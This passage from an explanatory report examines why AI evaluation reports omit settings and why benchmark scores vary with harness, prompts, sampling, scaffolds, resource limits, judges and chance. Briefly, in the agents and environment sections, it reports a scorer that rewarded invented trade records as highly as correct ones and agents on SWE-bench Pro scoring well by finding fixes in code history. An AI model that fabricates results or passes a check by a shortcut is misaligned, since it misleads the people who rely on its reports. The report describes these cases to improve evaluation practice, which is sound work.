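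The lack of an agreed format also can't be the whole explanation. McCaslin and colleagues found no widely used standard for reporting dangerous-capability evaluations, and a common format would presumably save companies some work. But Hugging Face has long offered a standard field for a model's emissions, and *Hugging Carbon* counts only 2,422 entries in it among more than two million repositories. Most people who upload models there have no public image to protect and wouldn't reveal trade secrets by reporting their energy use, so they probably leave the field empty because nobody asks them to fill it.

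### Academic authors

Commercial pressure doesn't seem to be the only cause of poor reporting, because academics have no product to launch and their reporting is also poor. In the social-impact study, academic release reports averaged 0.77 out of 3, compared with 0.56 for industry's, and did notably better on environmental costs. However, the comparison includes only eight academic models.

Radiology is a useful comparison because researchers there have had checklists for AI studies for years, yet reporting is still inconsistent. AuntMinnieEurope's *Perspective* summarises a March 2026 article in *European Radiology* by Samuel White and colleagues that asks why. Authors often think about reporting only when they write the final manuscript, by which time they may have lost details of the method. Journals and funders endorse the checklists but enforce them unevenly. The checklists overlap,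 and some are so long and technical that authors can't tell how much detail is enough. Privacy rules or custom-built software can also prevent authors from sharing their data and code.

This is informed opinion, and White and colleagues didn't measure how much each barrier contributes. But it suggests that academics face a similar incentive problem. An author is rewarded when a journal accepts the paper. If reviewers accept it without the settings, the author has little reason to go back and recover them. White and colleagues propose that journals and funders make complete reporting a condition of publication or funding, which would give authors a reason to do so.

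The third parties' average of 2.64 is consistent with the gaps that the June audit found in third-party results, because the volunteers in the social-impact study gave full marks for enough detail to understand an evaluation. A paper can provide that much detail and still omit the output limit.

### Why silence doesn't give companies away

Economic theory predicts something very different from these findings. In the theory's simplest form, a seller with nothing to hide will disclose, so buyers should assume the worst about any seller who doesn't. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981.

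Suppose many firms sell products whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost. It may stay silent but can't lie, and buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If every firm is silent, buyers expect the average, 50, so every firm above 50 would earn more by disclosing. Once those firms have disclosed, buyers realise that the silent ones are all below 50 and expect 25 from them. Now the firms between 25 and 50 do better by disclosing, so buyers lower their expectation of the rest to 12.5. The cut-off keeps halving until every firm has disclosed, except perhaps one at exactly zero, which has nothing to gain or lose. Economists call this unravelling.

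*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a more general result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. Buyers end up knowing everything that matters to their decision. In the proof, which Milgrom credits largely to Grossman, no salesman accepts an estimate below the product's true value, because he could disclose the data instead. Sensible buyers' estimates must also be right on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high.

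Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a developer who gave its model one attempt per question would say so, to distinguish itself from developers who allowed five. Readers would assume that any developer who didn't report the number of attempts had allowed many. In practice, developers often omit such details and seem to suffer little for it, so some of the theory's assumptions must be wrong here.

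The first assumption is that disclosure is free. Suppose instead that it costs a firm as much as it would lose if buyers expected 10 points less quality. Firms below 20 now stay silent. Buyers expect a quality of 10 from a silent firm, so a firm at 20 would raise their expectations by 10 points if it disclosed, which only covers the cost. In general, the cut-off is twice the cost, so nobody discloses at a cost of 50. Reporting a temperature takes almost no work, but a thorough bias evaluation can take months, and publishing the energy used for training also means giving up some secrecy.

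Milgrom also assumes that buyers treat silence with extreme suspicion. If half of the buyers ignored silence and still expected 50, firms below about 33 would stay silent even if disclosure cost nothing. The silent firms would average about 17, so the trusting buyers would overestimate them by about 33 points. Adding a disclosure cost of 10 would raise the cut-off to about 47, and nearly half of the firms would stay silent.

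Experiments suggest that many people are this trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some participants decided whether to disclose private information to others, who then had to act on what they knew. Participants disclosed good information and withheld bad information. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback on their mistakes. The people withholding information predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and those predictions were closely related to how much they withheld.

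Readers of AI evaluations seldom get this kind of feedback. A customer who trusts an undocumented score may never find out that the model was worse than it looked. Professional buyers and regulators may be more sceptical than the participants in an experiment, though, so the experiment's findings may not fully apply to them.

News coverage of ChatGPT's energy use, for which the company hadn't supplied a figure, gives some idea of how the public responds to missing information. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles on the subject from before mid-April 2025. In 53 of them, journalists repeated an estimate that a query uses about 3 watt-hours, or ten times as much as a Google search. The estimate combined a 2023 remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no inside knowledge of ChatGPT, with a figure for search that Google had published in 2009. Journalists called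 for transparency or caution in only 5% of the articles.

Users don't seem to avoid developers that disclose little, either. In May 2025, 84% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, went to models for which outsiders had neither environmental figures nor enough information to estimate them. Many of those users may not care about emissions, in which case developers gain little by disclosing them.

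Buyers must also know that the firm has something to disclose. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets a buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of a model report usually can't tell whether a company ran a bias test and disliked the result or never ran one. If half of the firms in the example had no evidence of their own quality, those with evidence would stay silent whenever their quality was below about 41, because buyers couldn't distinguish them from firms that had nothing to report.

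Finally, readers must be able to tell which of two disclosures is better. In the example, everyone understands that 70 is higher than 40. But if one developer publishes emissions for a single training run and another also counts failed runs and hardware manufacture, the more thorough developer may look worse. Good performers then gain less by disclosing, and without their disclosures silence doesn't look suspicious, so the process may never start.

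Milgrom also considers a suspicious buyer who has time to take in only a few facts. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst of these. A reader could treat a table of selected benchmarks in the same way, but would need to know which other benchmarks the developer could have included.

A column on the economics site VoxEU about the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company doesn't disclose information. The Evaluation Cards website does something similar by showing missing settings as gaps. If more readers noticed the gaps and thought less of the scores, developers would have a stronger reason to report the missing settings.

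### When an omission is reasonable

Some omissions are sensible. Every detail takes time to write and check, and makes the rest of a report harder to find. If only a handful of specialists would use a detail, a developer may do more good by spending the time on another evaluation. Reuel and colleagues warn that long reporting requirements can burden small developers more than large ones. Such requirements may also encourage companies to fill in forms without improving their evaluations.

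Other omissions keep a benchmark's questions out of training data or hazardous details away from attackers. McCaslin and colleagues advise companies to show the hazardous details to an independent body that can vouch for the test.

These reasons don't justify the most common gaps. The temperature, output limit and number of attempts fit on one line, and publishing them seems unlikely to help an attacker or spoil a benchmark. If a report is already long, these details can go in an appendix or a downloadable file.

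Reasonable omissions can also make unreasonable ones harder to detect. If some companies withhold results to protect the public and others do so because the results are embarrassing, a reader who sees only that results are missing can't tell which reason applies. A company with a good reason can reduce this doubt by listing what it left out and why.

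## Why many published scores cannot be reproduced

A benchmark score is the output of a procedure, and the model is only one of the inputs:

score = f(model version, items, prompt, sampling, harness, scaffold, budget, scorer)

Sampling covers temperature and similar settings. The budget covers every limit on the run, such as output length, number of attempts, time and memory. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, use a shorter version with only the model, the scaffold and the scorer. They point out that a leaderboard uses one scaffold and one scorer but presents the result as a property of the model alone.

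Researchers can check a score by rerunning the tester's own code or by rewriting the test from its published description. Rerunning the code is quicker, but it repeats any mistake in the code. Rewriting the test also checks whether the description is complete, and it is often the only option, since scores in public databases usually come without their settings. For either check, a report needs to include roughly the following details.

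| Input | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, the company that served it, numerical precision if known |
| Items | Benchmark version, the items used or dropped, order of the answer options |
| Prompt | Full text, including worked examples and any formatting the model expects |
| Sampling | Temperature and related settings, number of runs, spread between runs |
| Harness | Name, exact code version, versions of supporting software |
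| Scaffold | Name, version, tools, and the steps it carries out without the model |
| Budget | Output limit, reasoning effort, attempts, time, memory and processor limits |
| Scorer | Scoring code and formula, or the judge's version, prompt and settings |

### LLaMA 65B on MMLU

In 2023, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard gave LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta, a score of 48.8 on MMLU, much lower than the score in Meta's paper. In a forum thread titled *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one user pointed out that Meta mentioned custom prompts but didn't disclose them. Another user ran the test with HELM and got close to Meta's figure.

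Hugging Face then ran the same benchmark through three programs: the original code from MMLU's creators (which Meta had adapted), HELM, and lm-eval-harness (which the leaderboard used). Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the results, shown here as percentages.

| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
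| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

All three programs gave the model five worked examples before each question, but their prompts differed slightly. The original code and HELM began the prompt with a line naming the subject, which lm-eval-harness left out. HELM and lm-eval-harness put "Question:" before the question, and lm-eval-harness also put "Choices:" before the options.

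The programs also scored the model's answers differently. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. The original code took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability. HELM had the model write its answer, so a model that gave some other word a higher probability than all four letters was marked wrong. The version of lm-eval-harness then in use compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each with its letter and its full text. A model could therefore give the right letter the highest probability and still be marked wrong because it gave the text after the letter a low one. These scoring differences probably explain most of the 15-point gap, but the prompts differed too, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

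Anyone can rerun all three scores, because Hugging Face published the exact version of each program. But a reader trying to rebuild Meta's score from the model, the benchmark and Meta's paper would have matched it only by happening to choose the right program. The reader could not have corrected for a different choice afterwards either, because the effect varied by model. Switching from the original code to lm-eval-harness lowered LLaMA 65B's score by 15 points but raised GPT-NeoX-20B's by seven, and it put Falcon-40B ahead of LLaMA 65B.

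Contributors to lm-eval-harness later rewrote its MMLU test to match the original code, so a reader needs the program's version as well as its name to know which method was used. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a run in which every model was given the same five examples per subject. The HELM team published all the prompts and predictions, so readers can see exactly what each model received and wrote.

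### Two perplexities from one loss

Differences in the scoring formula can cause the same confusion even when the model's output is the same. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Researchers often use it to check how much compression has degraded a model.

To calculate it, a program goes through the text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the program takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and records the negative natural logarithm of that probability as the loss. It adds these up to get the total loss L, and then computes

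perplexity = exp(L / N)

where N is a count. Some programs count tokens, others count words or bytes.

Batzner and colleagues report two perplexities for Llama-2-7B on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, both calculated from the same total loss. A script released with the compression method GPTQ divides the loss by the number of tokens and gives 5.47, while lm-eval-harness divides it by the number of words and gives 8.79.

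The logarithm of each perplexity is the loss per unit: 1.70 per token and 2.17 per word. Dividing the second by the first gives the number of tokens per word, about 1.28, because the total loss is the same in both. For OPT-6.7B, the perplexities are 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word, which gives about 1.05 tokens per word. The two models split text into tokens differently, so no single conversion works for both. Applying Llama's ratio to OPT's per-token perplexity of 10.86 would give a per-word perplexity of about 21 instead of 12.29.

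Suppose a researcher compresses Llama-2-7B, measures a perplexity of 6.0 per token, and compares it with a published figure of 8.79 for the original model, which is per word. Compression would seem to have improved the model, although it raised the per-token perplexity from 5.47. Labelling each figure "per token" or "per word" would prevent this mistake, and publishing the total loss with the token and word counts would let readers convert between the two. To reproduce a score, readers also need to know how the text was split, because programs that split a long text differently give the model different amounts of context, which changes the loss itself.

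### Items, prompts and sampling

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how ordinary evaluation settings affect scores, mostly for small open models trained to reason through mathematics problems. Both used AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that the 2024 set has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points to a model's score.

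Testers who report scores on the same benchmark may have used different versions of its questions. Several versions of AIME circulate, and only some describe the figures that accompany certain problems. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, switching versions changed scores by up to 3.9 points. For GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, the official files don't specify the order of the options, and some harnesses always put the correct answer first. Changing the order of the options or the position of the correct answer usually changed scores by more than five points, and models did best when the correct answer came first.

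These effects are well above random variation. Zhu and colleagues averaged 64 attempts per question, and when they repeated a whole test with nothing changed, the score moved by at most 1.4 points. Putting the instruction before the question instead of after it changed scores by less than two points, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary rerun.

Testers sometimes drop items too. According to Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be from about 67% to 71%.

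Sampling settings had larger effects. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1, accuracy changed by up to 15 points. Varying top-p, a setting that restricts the model to its more probable next words, changed accuracy by up to 8 points. Low limits on output length also reduced scores.

They also ran the same models on five computer clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on the 2024 AIME questions. Some of that is probably due to chance. One model in the most affected family had scores with a standard deviation of 6 points between runs. If each cluster's figure was an average of ten runs, as in most of their AIME tests, the highest and lowest figures from five identical clusters would typically differ by about 4 points.

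Prompts may matter less for newer models on simple tests. Epoch AI found that four evaluation programs used four different prompts for GPQA Diamond, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. When it tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but they varied by a similar amount when it changed nothing. Developers' own scores on this benchmark also match independent ones. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so Epoch AI could have missed an effect of a few points, but a gap as large as LLaMA 65B's seems unlikely here. Testers still can't know in advance which settings will matter for the next model, so they have good reason to record all of them.

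Some published improvements disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models. The makers of OpenRS, a family of small models, had reported gains of 10 to 15% from further training. In the new tests, the three OpenRS models averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 on the 2024 AIME questions. The model they started from averaged 28.7, and its runs had a standard deviation of 4.8, which is larger than any of the three gains. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, improved significantly, to 37.0.

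Missing settings don't fully explain the OpenRS result, because the harness, temperature, output limit and number of attempts its makers used are all known. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute many gains like this one to unclear comparisons and unreported variation. A complete list of the new model's settings is of limited help if the starting model was tested with a different setup.

### Rerunning HELM

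Batzner and colleagues used unusually detailed records to try to reproduce HELM's results for three open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 benchmarks. They ran HELM themselves and compared the scores item by item. They could make this comparison for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

The other three involved Entity-Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same product. Both sides had drawn 1,000 examples from the same files with the same random seed and given them the same identification numbers, but the two sets had no examples in common. HELM builds a table of candidates and selects rows by position, and a newer version of pandas, a common data-handling library, put the rows in a different order. Matching by identification number would have paired 1,000 unrelated questions without any warning. Batzner and colleagues noticed because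 they matched items by content. They reproduced each side's set of questions by running HELM with each version of pandas. Recording the selected items or the pandas version, as well as the seed, would have prevented the problem.

On the SyntheticReasoning-Natural benchmark, Pythia's official answers were all empty and scored zero, while the local run produced real answers and a low score above zero. HELM was set to end each answer at the first line break. In the official run, which went through the hosting company Together AI, every answer began with a line break, so nothing was left after the cut. The local run used different software and didn't have this problem.

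Because HELM had published the raw answers, outsiders could see that the zero didn't reflect the model's reasoning. The summary score alone would have looked like an ordinary failure on a hard test. But better reporting could only have exposed the error, not corrected it. Someone at HELM would still have had to read the answers and fix the run. Finding the cause took some work, because the hosting company's role was recorded only in HELM's lower-level files and source code.

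On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the marks agreed for each model. That is roughly what chance would produce. HELM's settings for this test include a temperature of 1, so the model's answers vary from run to run. If a model has probability p of earning a given mark, two independent runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

because either both succeed or both fail. With p at 4% for every mark, the runs would agree about 92% of the time. The match is only approximate, partly because HELM's settings call for five answers per question but its official file contains just one. A tester who publishes the temperature and the results of several runs lets readers predict this kind of disagreement. No amount of disclosure will make the individual answers match.

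Batzner and colleagues couldn't explain a few remaining differences, mostly in Pythia's answers. The two sides may have used different model files, numerical precision or low-level software. A fuller record of how the host ran the model might have revealed the cause, if the host had been willing to provide one.

### Agents and their scaffolds

Agents are harder to test reproducibly because each action affects what the agent sees next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures on SWE-bench Verified. They repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't help. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed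 different strategies.

The standard deviation between runs was often around 1.5 points. With that much variation, two runs with identical settings would differ by more than 4 points about one time in 20. A person who reruns a published test and scores 3 points lower has not shown that the original was wrong. To judge the difference, they need to know how many runs the published score was based on and how much the scores varied between those runs.

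Scores on single tasks vary much more between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, includes an expense claim task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), based on more than 500 runs of 14 models, recommends reporting how each task's result varies across runs. Two agents may both solve 70% of tasks, but a user can work around failures much more easily when an agent always fails on the same tasks than when it fails on different ones each time.

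Changing the scaffold can alter a score far more than rerunning the test. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in a simple scaffold they had written and 34.9% in another, R2E-Gym. DeepSWE, whose developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, scored 31.4% in the simple scaffold and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. The store behind *Every Eval Ever* includes results from CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in Claude Code and 42.2% in CORE-Agent, while the older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% in Claude Code and 51.1% in CORE-Agent. An attempt to reproduce a published score with the wrong scaffold can therefore produce a result that is tens of points too high or too low.

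Epoch AI reports that the choice of scaffold changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Even a report that names the scaffold may not show how the model ran, because, according to Epoch AI, some agent tools adjust reasoning effort in ways that testers can neither see nor correct.

A scaffold may also carry out many of the steps that a test is meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues found this in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent must collect trade records from an unreliable data service and clean them. The original scaffold automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script without a language model scored 96.8. The scorer checked the format and the agent's own account of its work but never compared the records with the correct ones,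 so invented records received the same score as correct ones, 0.987 out of 1.

When Zhang and colleagues left the scaffold's steps to the models and marked the records for correctness, eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.974. Rerunning the original test would have revealed almost nothing about the models, although its scores were extremely reproducible. Two unrelated models had even received identical scores on every run of one task. A list of the scaffold's steps would have warned readers, and the published scoring code made it possible to demonstrate the fault.

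### Time, memory and the test environment

When an agent writes and runs programs, its score depends partly on the computer's memory and processing power. Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which agents complete tasks through a command line, recommends an amount of each for every task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* attributes a mismatch between the company's scores and the official leaderboard to differences in how these recommendations were enforced. Anthropic's system killed a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's system tolerated brief overruns.

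Anthropic then ran one Claude model under six resource limits, ranging from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same harness and tasks.

| Limit | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | Within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because the agent would have failed most of the crashed tasks anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so the agent was solving tasks it couldn't solve before. On one statistics task, for example, some models first install a large set of data-analysis packages. Under strict limits, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models write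 the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory.

Generous and strict resource limits are both reasonable, but they test somewhat different skills. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the resources guaranteed for each task and the limit at which the system kills the task. It saw the same pattern in several of its own models but hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

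Time limits can matter in the same way. Anthropic noticed, but didn't measure, variation in success rates with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly. Even if a tester recorded the start time of every run, nobody could recreate that day's traffic on the company's servers.

The test environment also includes what the agent can look up. Cursor, which sells coding software, reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor blocked most internet access and the code's history, where agents had been finding the fixes.

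Maintainers change these environments as they find faults. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench changed 28 tasks, and the largest gains came where agents had failed because of outdated components, unsuitable resource limits or badly specified tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Snorkel AI shows that the score for Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1 points after the changes. That is larger than most gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard, but readers cannot account for it if a report gives only the name "Terminal-Bench" and not the version. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set resource limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0.

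### Model judges and hosted models

When a second language model marks the answers, a change to that judge's version, prompt, temperature or host can change the score even if the tested model stays the same. Some tests use yet another model, such as the one that plays the customer in tau-bench, a test of customer service. Epoch AI says that the choice of this extra model can have a sizeable effect, but gives no figure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to keep the judge's logs as well as those of the tested model. An outsider with both sets of logs can have people or another judge mark the same answers again.

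Most testers reach large models through a company's servers, and the company controls many of the settings. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and kept everything else constant. Every model's score differed between hosts. Some hosts refused requests when busy, some returned empty or incomplete answers, and some cut answers off below the limit they advertised. Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers, which it doesn't normally do for its published scores, so a careful tester would see smaller differences.

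One of the faults would have misled even a reader with a full list of settings. When Epoch AI sent requests for gpt-oss to Amazon's service through OpenRouter, the reasoning-effort setting didn't arrive correctly, and the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. A tester could have honestly reported "high effort" for a run that never used it. The raw answers and their token counts would have helped to reveal the fault, because higher effort normally produces longer reasoning.

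Testers often look for such faults by checking whether they can match a score the developer has already published. The International Network recommends trying this on a few items first and investigating any large discrepancy. This is a sensible way to catch a broken setup, but a tester who keeps adjusting the setup until the scores agree, and stops there, no longer provides an independent check on the developer. Publishing the first result and each later change would let readers see how much the developer's score influenced the tester's final score.

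Hosted models also change, so the same service can return different scores at different times, as the technology podcast Latent Space pointed out in an interview with the lead maintainer of the Open LLM Leaderboard. An exact version name helps only if the company keeps that version unchanged and available. Once the company withdraws a closed model, nobody outside it can rerun the test, however complete the report. Pythia is still available to download, so Batzner and colleagues could run it themselves and compare its answers with HELM's empty ones.

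If the tester published every prompt and answer, others can check the marking, try a different scoring rule and look for empty or truncated replies even after the model becomes unavailable. But they can't find out whether the model would have given the same answers a second time, so the tester has to measure that variation while the model is available.

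## Why scores of different models are hard to compare

A buyer choosing between two models seldom wants to rerun a benchmark. They want to know whether model B, which scored 87, will serve them better than model A, which scored 83. Both scores might be perfectly reproducible and still not settle this, because the gap between them is a sum:

published difference = real difference + test conditions + chance + selection

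The real difference between two models is the gap that would remain if both were given a very long test under identical conditions. Test conditions are everything a tester chooses, including the settings, the scaffold and the version of the benchmark. Chance comes from which questions are on the test and from answers that vary from run to run, and it averages out over repeated tests. Selection means choosing what to publish after seeing the results. It usually favours whoever publishes, so it doesn't average out.

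Suppose model B is really one point better than model A. B's developer ran it at a higher effort setting, which added two points to its score, and published the best of several versions, which added another two. Bad luck with the questions took one point away. A buyer sees only that B leads by four points, a lead that could have arisen in many other ways, including some in which A is the better model.

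| Part of the difference | What a buyer needs to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Test conditions | Settings, scaffold and benchmark version for each model, or both models' results from one setup |
| Chance | Number of items and runs, and an interval for the difference |
| Selection | How many versions, runs and benchmarks the developer tried, and how it chose among them |
| Real difference | All of the above, or a fresh test of the released models |

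### Different test conditions

The answer format of a test can hide a difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows this with the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed to test how well models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. In OpenAI's model report for o3, the model had to pick one correct answer from a list, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

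They suggest that the easier format may no longer separate good models. That is plausible, but a score of 59% is well below the maximum, so there may be other reasons. OpenAI used an early variant with slightly different questions, and chance could also have hidden a real improvement.

OpenAI disclosed the single-answer format and couldn't have followed a recommendation that SecureBio hadn't yet published. But few readers would know from the words "single select" that the two models might rank differently on a harder version. Readers are more likely to be misled when they compare scores from different documents. A buyer who found o1's 59% and o3's 44% in separate documents would conclude that the newer model was 15 points worse.

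Model scores are also hard to compare with human scores. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores for its chemical and biological tests, so Reed and colleagues added them. They point out that the virology experts took a harder version of the test than the model did, because the model answered in multiple-choice format. Some of the model's advantage on that test may therefore come from having an easier task.

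Sometimes a tester publishes results under both conditions, which makes the comparison much clearer. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out what to do in unfamiliar game-like environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure.

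There is a reasonable case for each number. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, so a buyer should use 62.7% when comparing Astra with a rival that ran in the same harness. But customers can turn on the extra features, so the higher figure may be closer to what they would get. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect on the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when the company used its own programming interface. Subtracting a rival's standard score from Astra's 99.9% would be a mistake. In this case the ranking would still be correct, because Astra's standard score was well ahead of every other publicly released model's, but the lead would look far too large.

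A June 2026 audit by Reuel and colleagues included 181 cases in which at least two organisations reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark and metric. In 94 of them (52%), the scores differed by more than 5%.

The 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores sampling error, so it doesn't separate the effects of evaluation conditions from chance. On the 2024 AIME questions, two identical runs of the base model that Hochlehnert and colleagues retested would differ by more than 5 points nearly half the time. On MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, two runs would almost never differ that much by chance.

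Most of the 181 cases may involve MMLU-Pro, because 166 models in the corpus had results on it from at least two organisations. If so, most of the disagreements come from different conditions or from errors in collecting the data. The audit's headline figures don't include a breakdown that would confirm this. In those figures, the share over the threshold is much lower, at 7.2%, across all pairs of a model and a benchmark with more than one reporting party, but many of those pairs may have had no common metric to compare.

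When two scores disagree, the Evaluation Cards website lists the settings that differ, such as temperature or the number of worked examples, if both records include them.

### Chance and the number of questions

Now suppose that A and B each answered 100 questions under identical conditions, and nobody selected anything. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.83 × 0.17 / 100 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 100) ≈ 0.050

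or 5 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 10 points, so the 95% interval for B's lead runs from about −6 to +14. The result is compatible with B being much better and with B being somewhat worse.

This calculation treats the two sets of questions as independent samples. If both models answered the same questions, comparing their answers question by question usually gives a narrower interval, but readers can't do this from a table of totals.

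Readers often check whether the two models' own intervals overlap, which is a poor substitute for checking the interval for the difference. With 1,000 questions each, A's interval would be about 80.7 to 85.3 and B's about 84.9 to 89.1. These overlap slightly, yet the interval for the difference is 0.9 to 7.1, which excludes zero. Testers who want readers to compare two models should therefore publish the interval for the difference.

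Smaller gaps between scores take more questions to confirm. For scores of 83 and 87, each model would have to answer about 610 questions before the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The nine-point gap between o1 and o3 on the harder virology test would need about 225 questions per model. Readers can't make this rough check when a table omits the number of questions.

An interval can also describe either of two kinds of accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

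For a benchmark with n questions and K attempts at each, the usual formulas for the squared standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: W / (nK)

generalised accuracy: W / (nK) + B / n

W measures how inconsistent the model is across attempts at the same question. B measures how much its chance of success varies between questions. More attempts per question shrink only the term with W, so the tester needs more questions to shrink the term with B.

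If a model always gets the same 83 of 100 questions right and always fails the other 17, W is zero and its benchmark accuracy is 83% with no uncertainty. Its generalised accuracy is still uncertain by about 7 points either way, however often the tester repeats the run, because the model might do better or worse on another 100 questions. If a model instead has an 83% chance of answering each question correctly, one run leaves a margin of about 7 points for both kinds of accuracy, and ten runs reduce it to about 2 points.

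Real tests fall between these extremes. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, compares two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" has models judge whether arguments are valid. The models answered each penguin question more consistently than each Formal Fallacies question, but their success varied more from one penguin question to the next. Repeated runs of the penguin task would therefore do less to reduce uncertainty about how the models perform on that type of question.

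A buyer almost always cares about generalised accuracy, since their own questions won't be the ones in the benchmark. NIST warns that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. If B always solves 87 of the 100 questions and A always solves 83, B is certainly better on that benchmark, but the buyer still can't tell which would do better on another 100 questions. An unlabelled error bar could refer to either kind of accuracy.

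On crowded leaderboards, chance alone can explain nearly every score gap between adjacent models. Yang and Chen (2026) audited the first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, using 395 models' answers to 28,659 questions. They tested 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it, and only three passed an ordinary significance test. The median gap was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of what the test required.

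This finding is to be expected, because any ranking of nearly 400 models by score will put almost equal models next to each other. The audit doesn't show that models at the top are indistinguishable from those in the middle, but a buyer shouldn't prefer the model ranked 40th to the one ranked 41st on rank alone.

The leaderboard's large number of questions also doesn't guarantee a precise average. It weights six benchmarks equally, so the smallest ones can contribute most of the uncertainty. In a two-benchmark example from Yang and Chen, MMLU had 14,042 questions and GSM8K had 1,319, but GSM8K accounted for about 91% of the variance in the average. Readers need the number of questions in each benchmark as well as the total.

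### Publishing the best of several attempts

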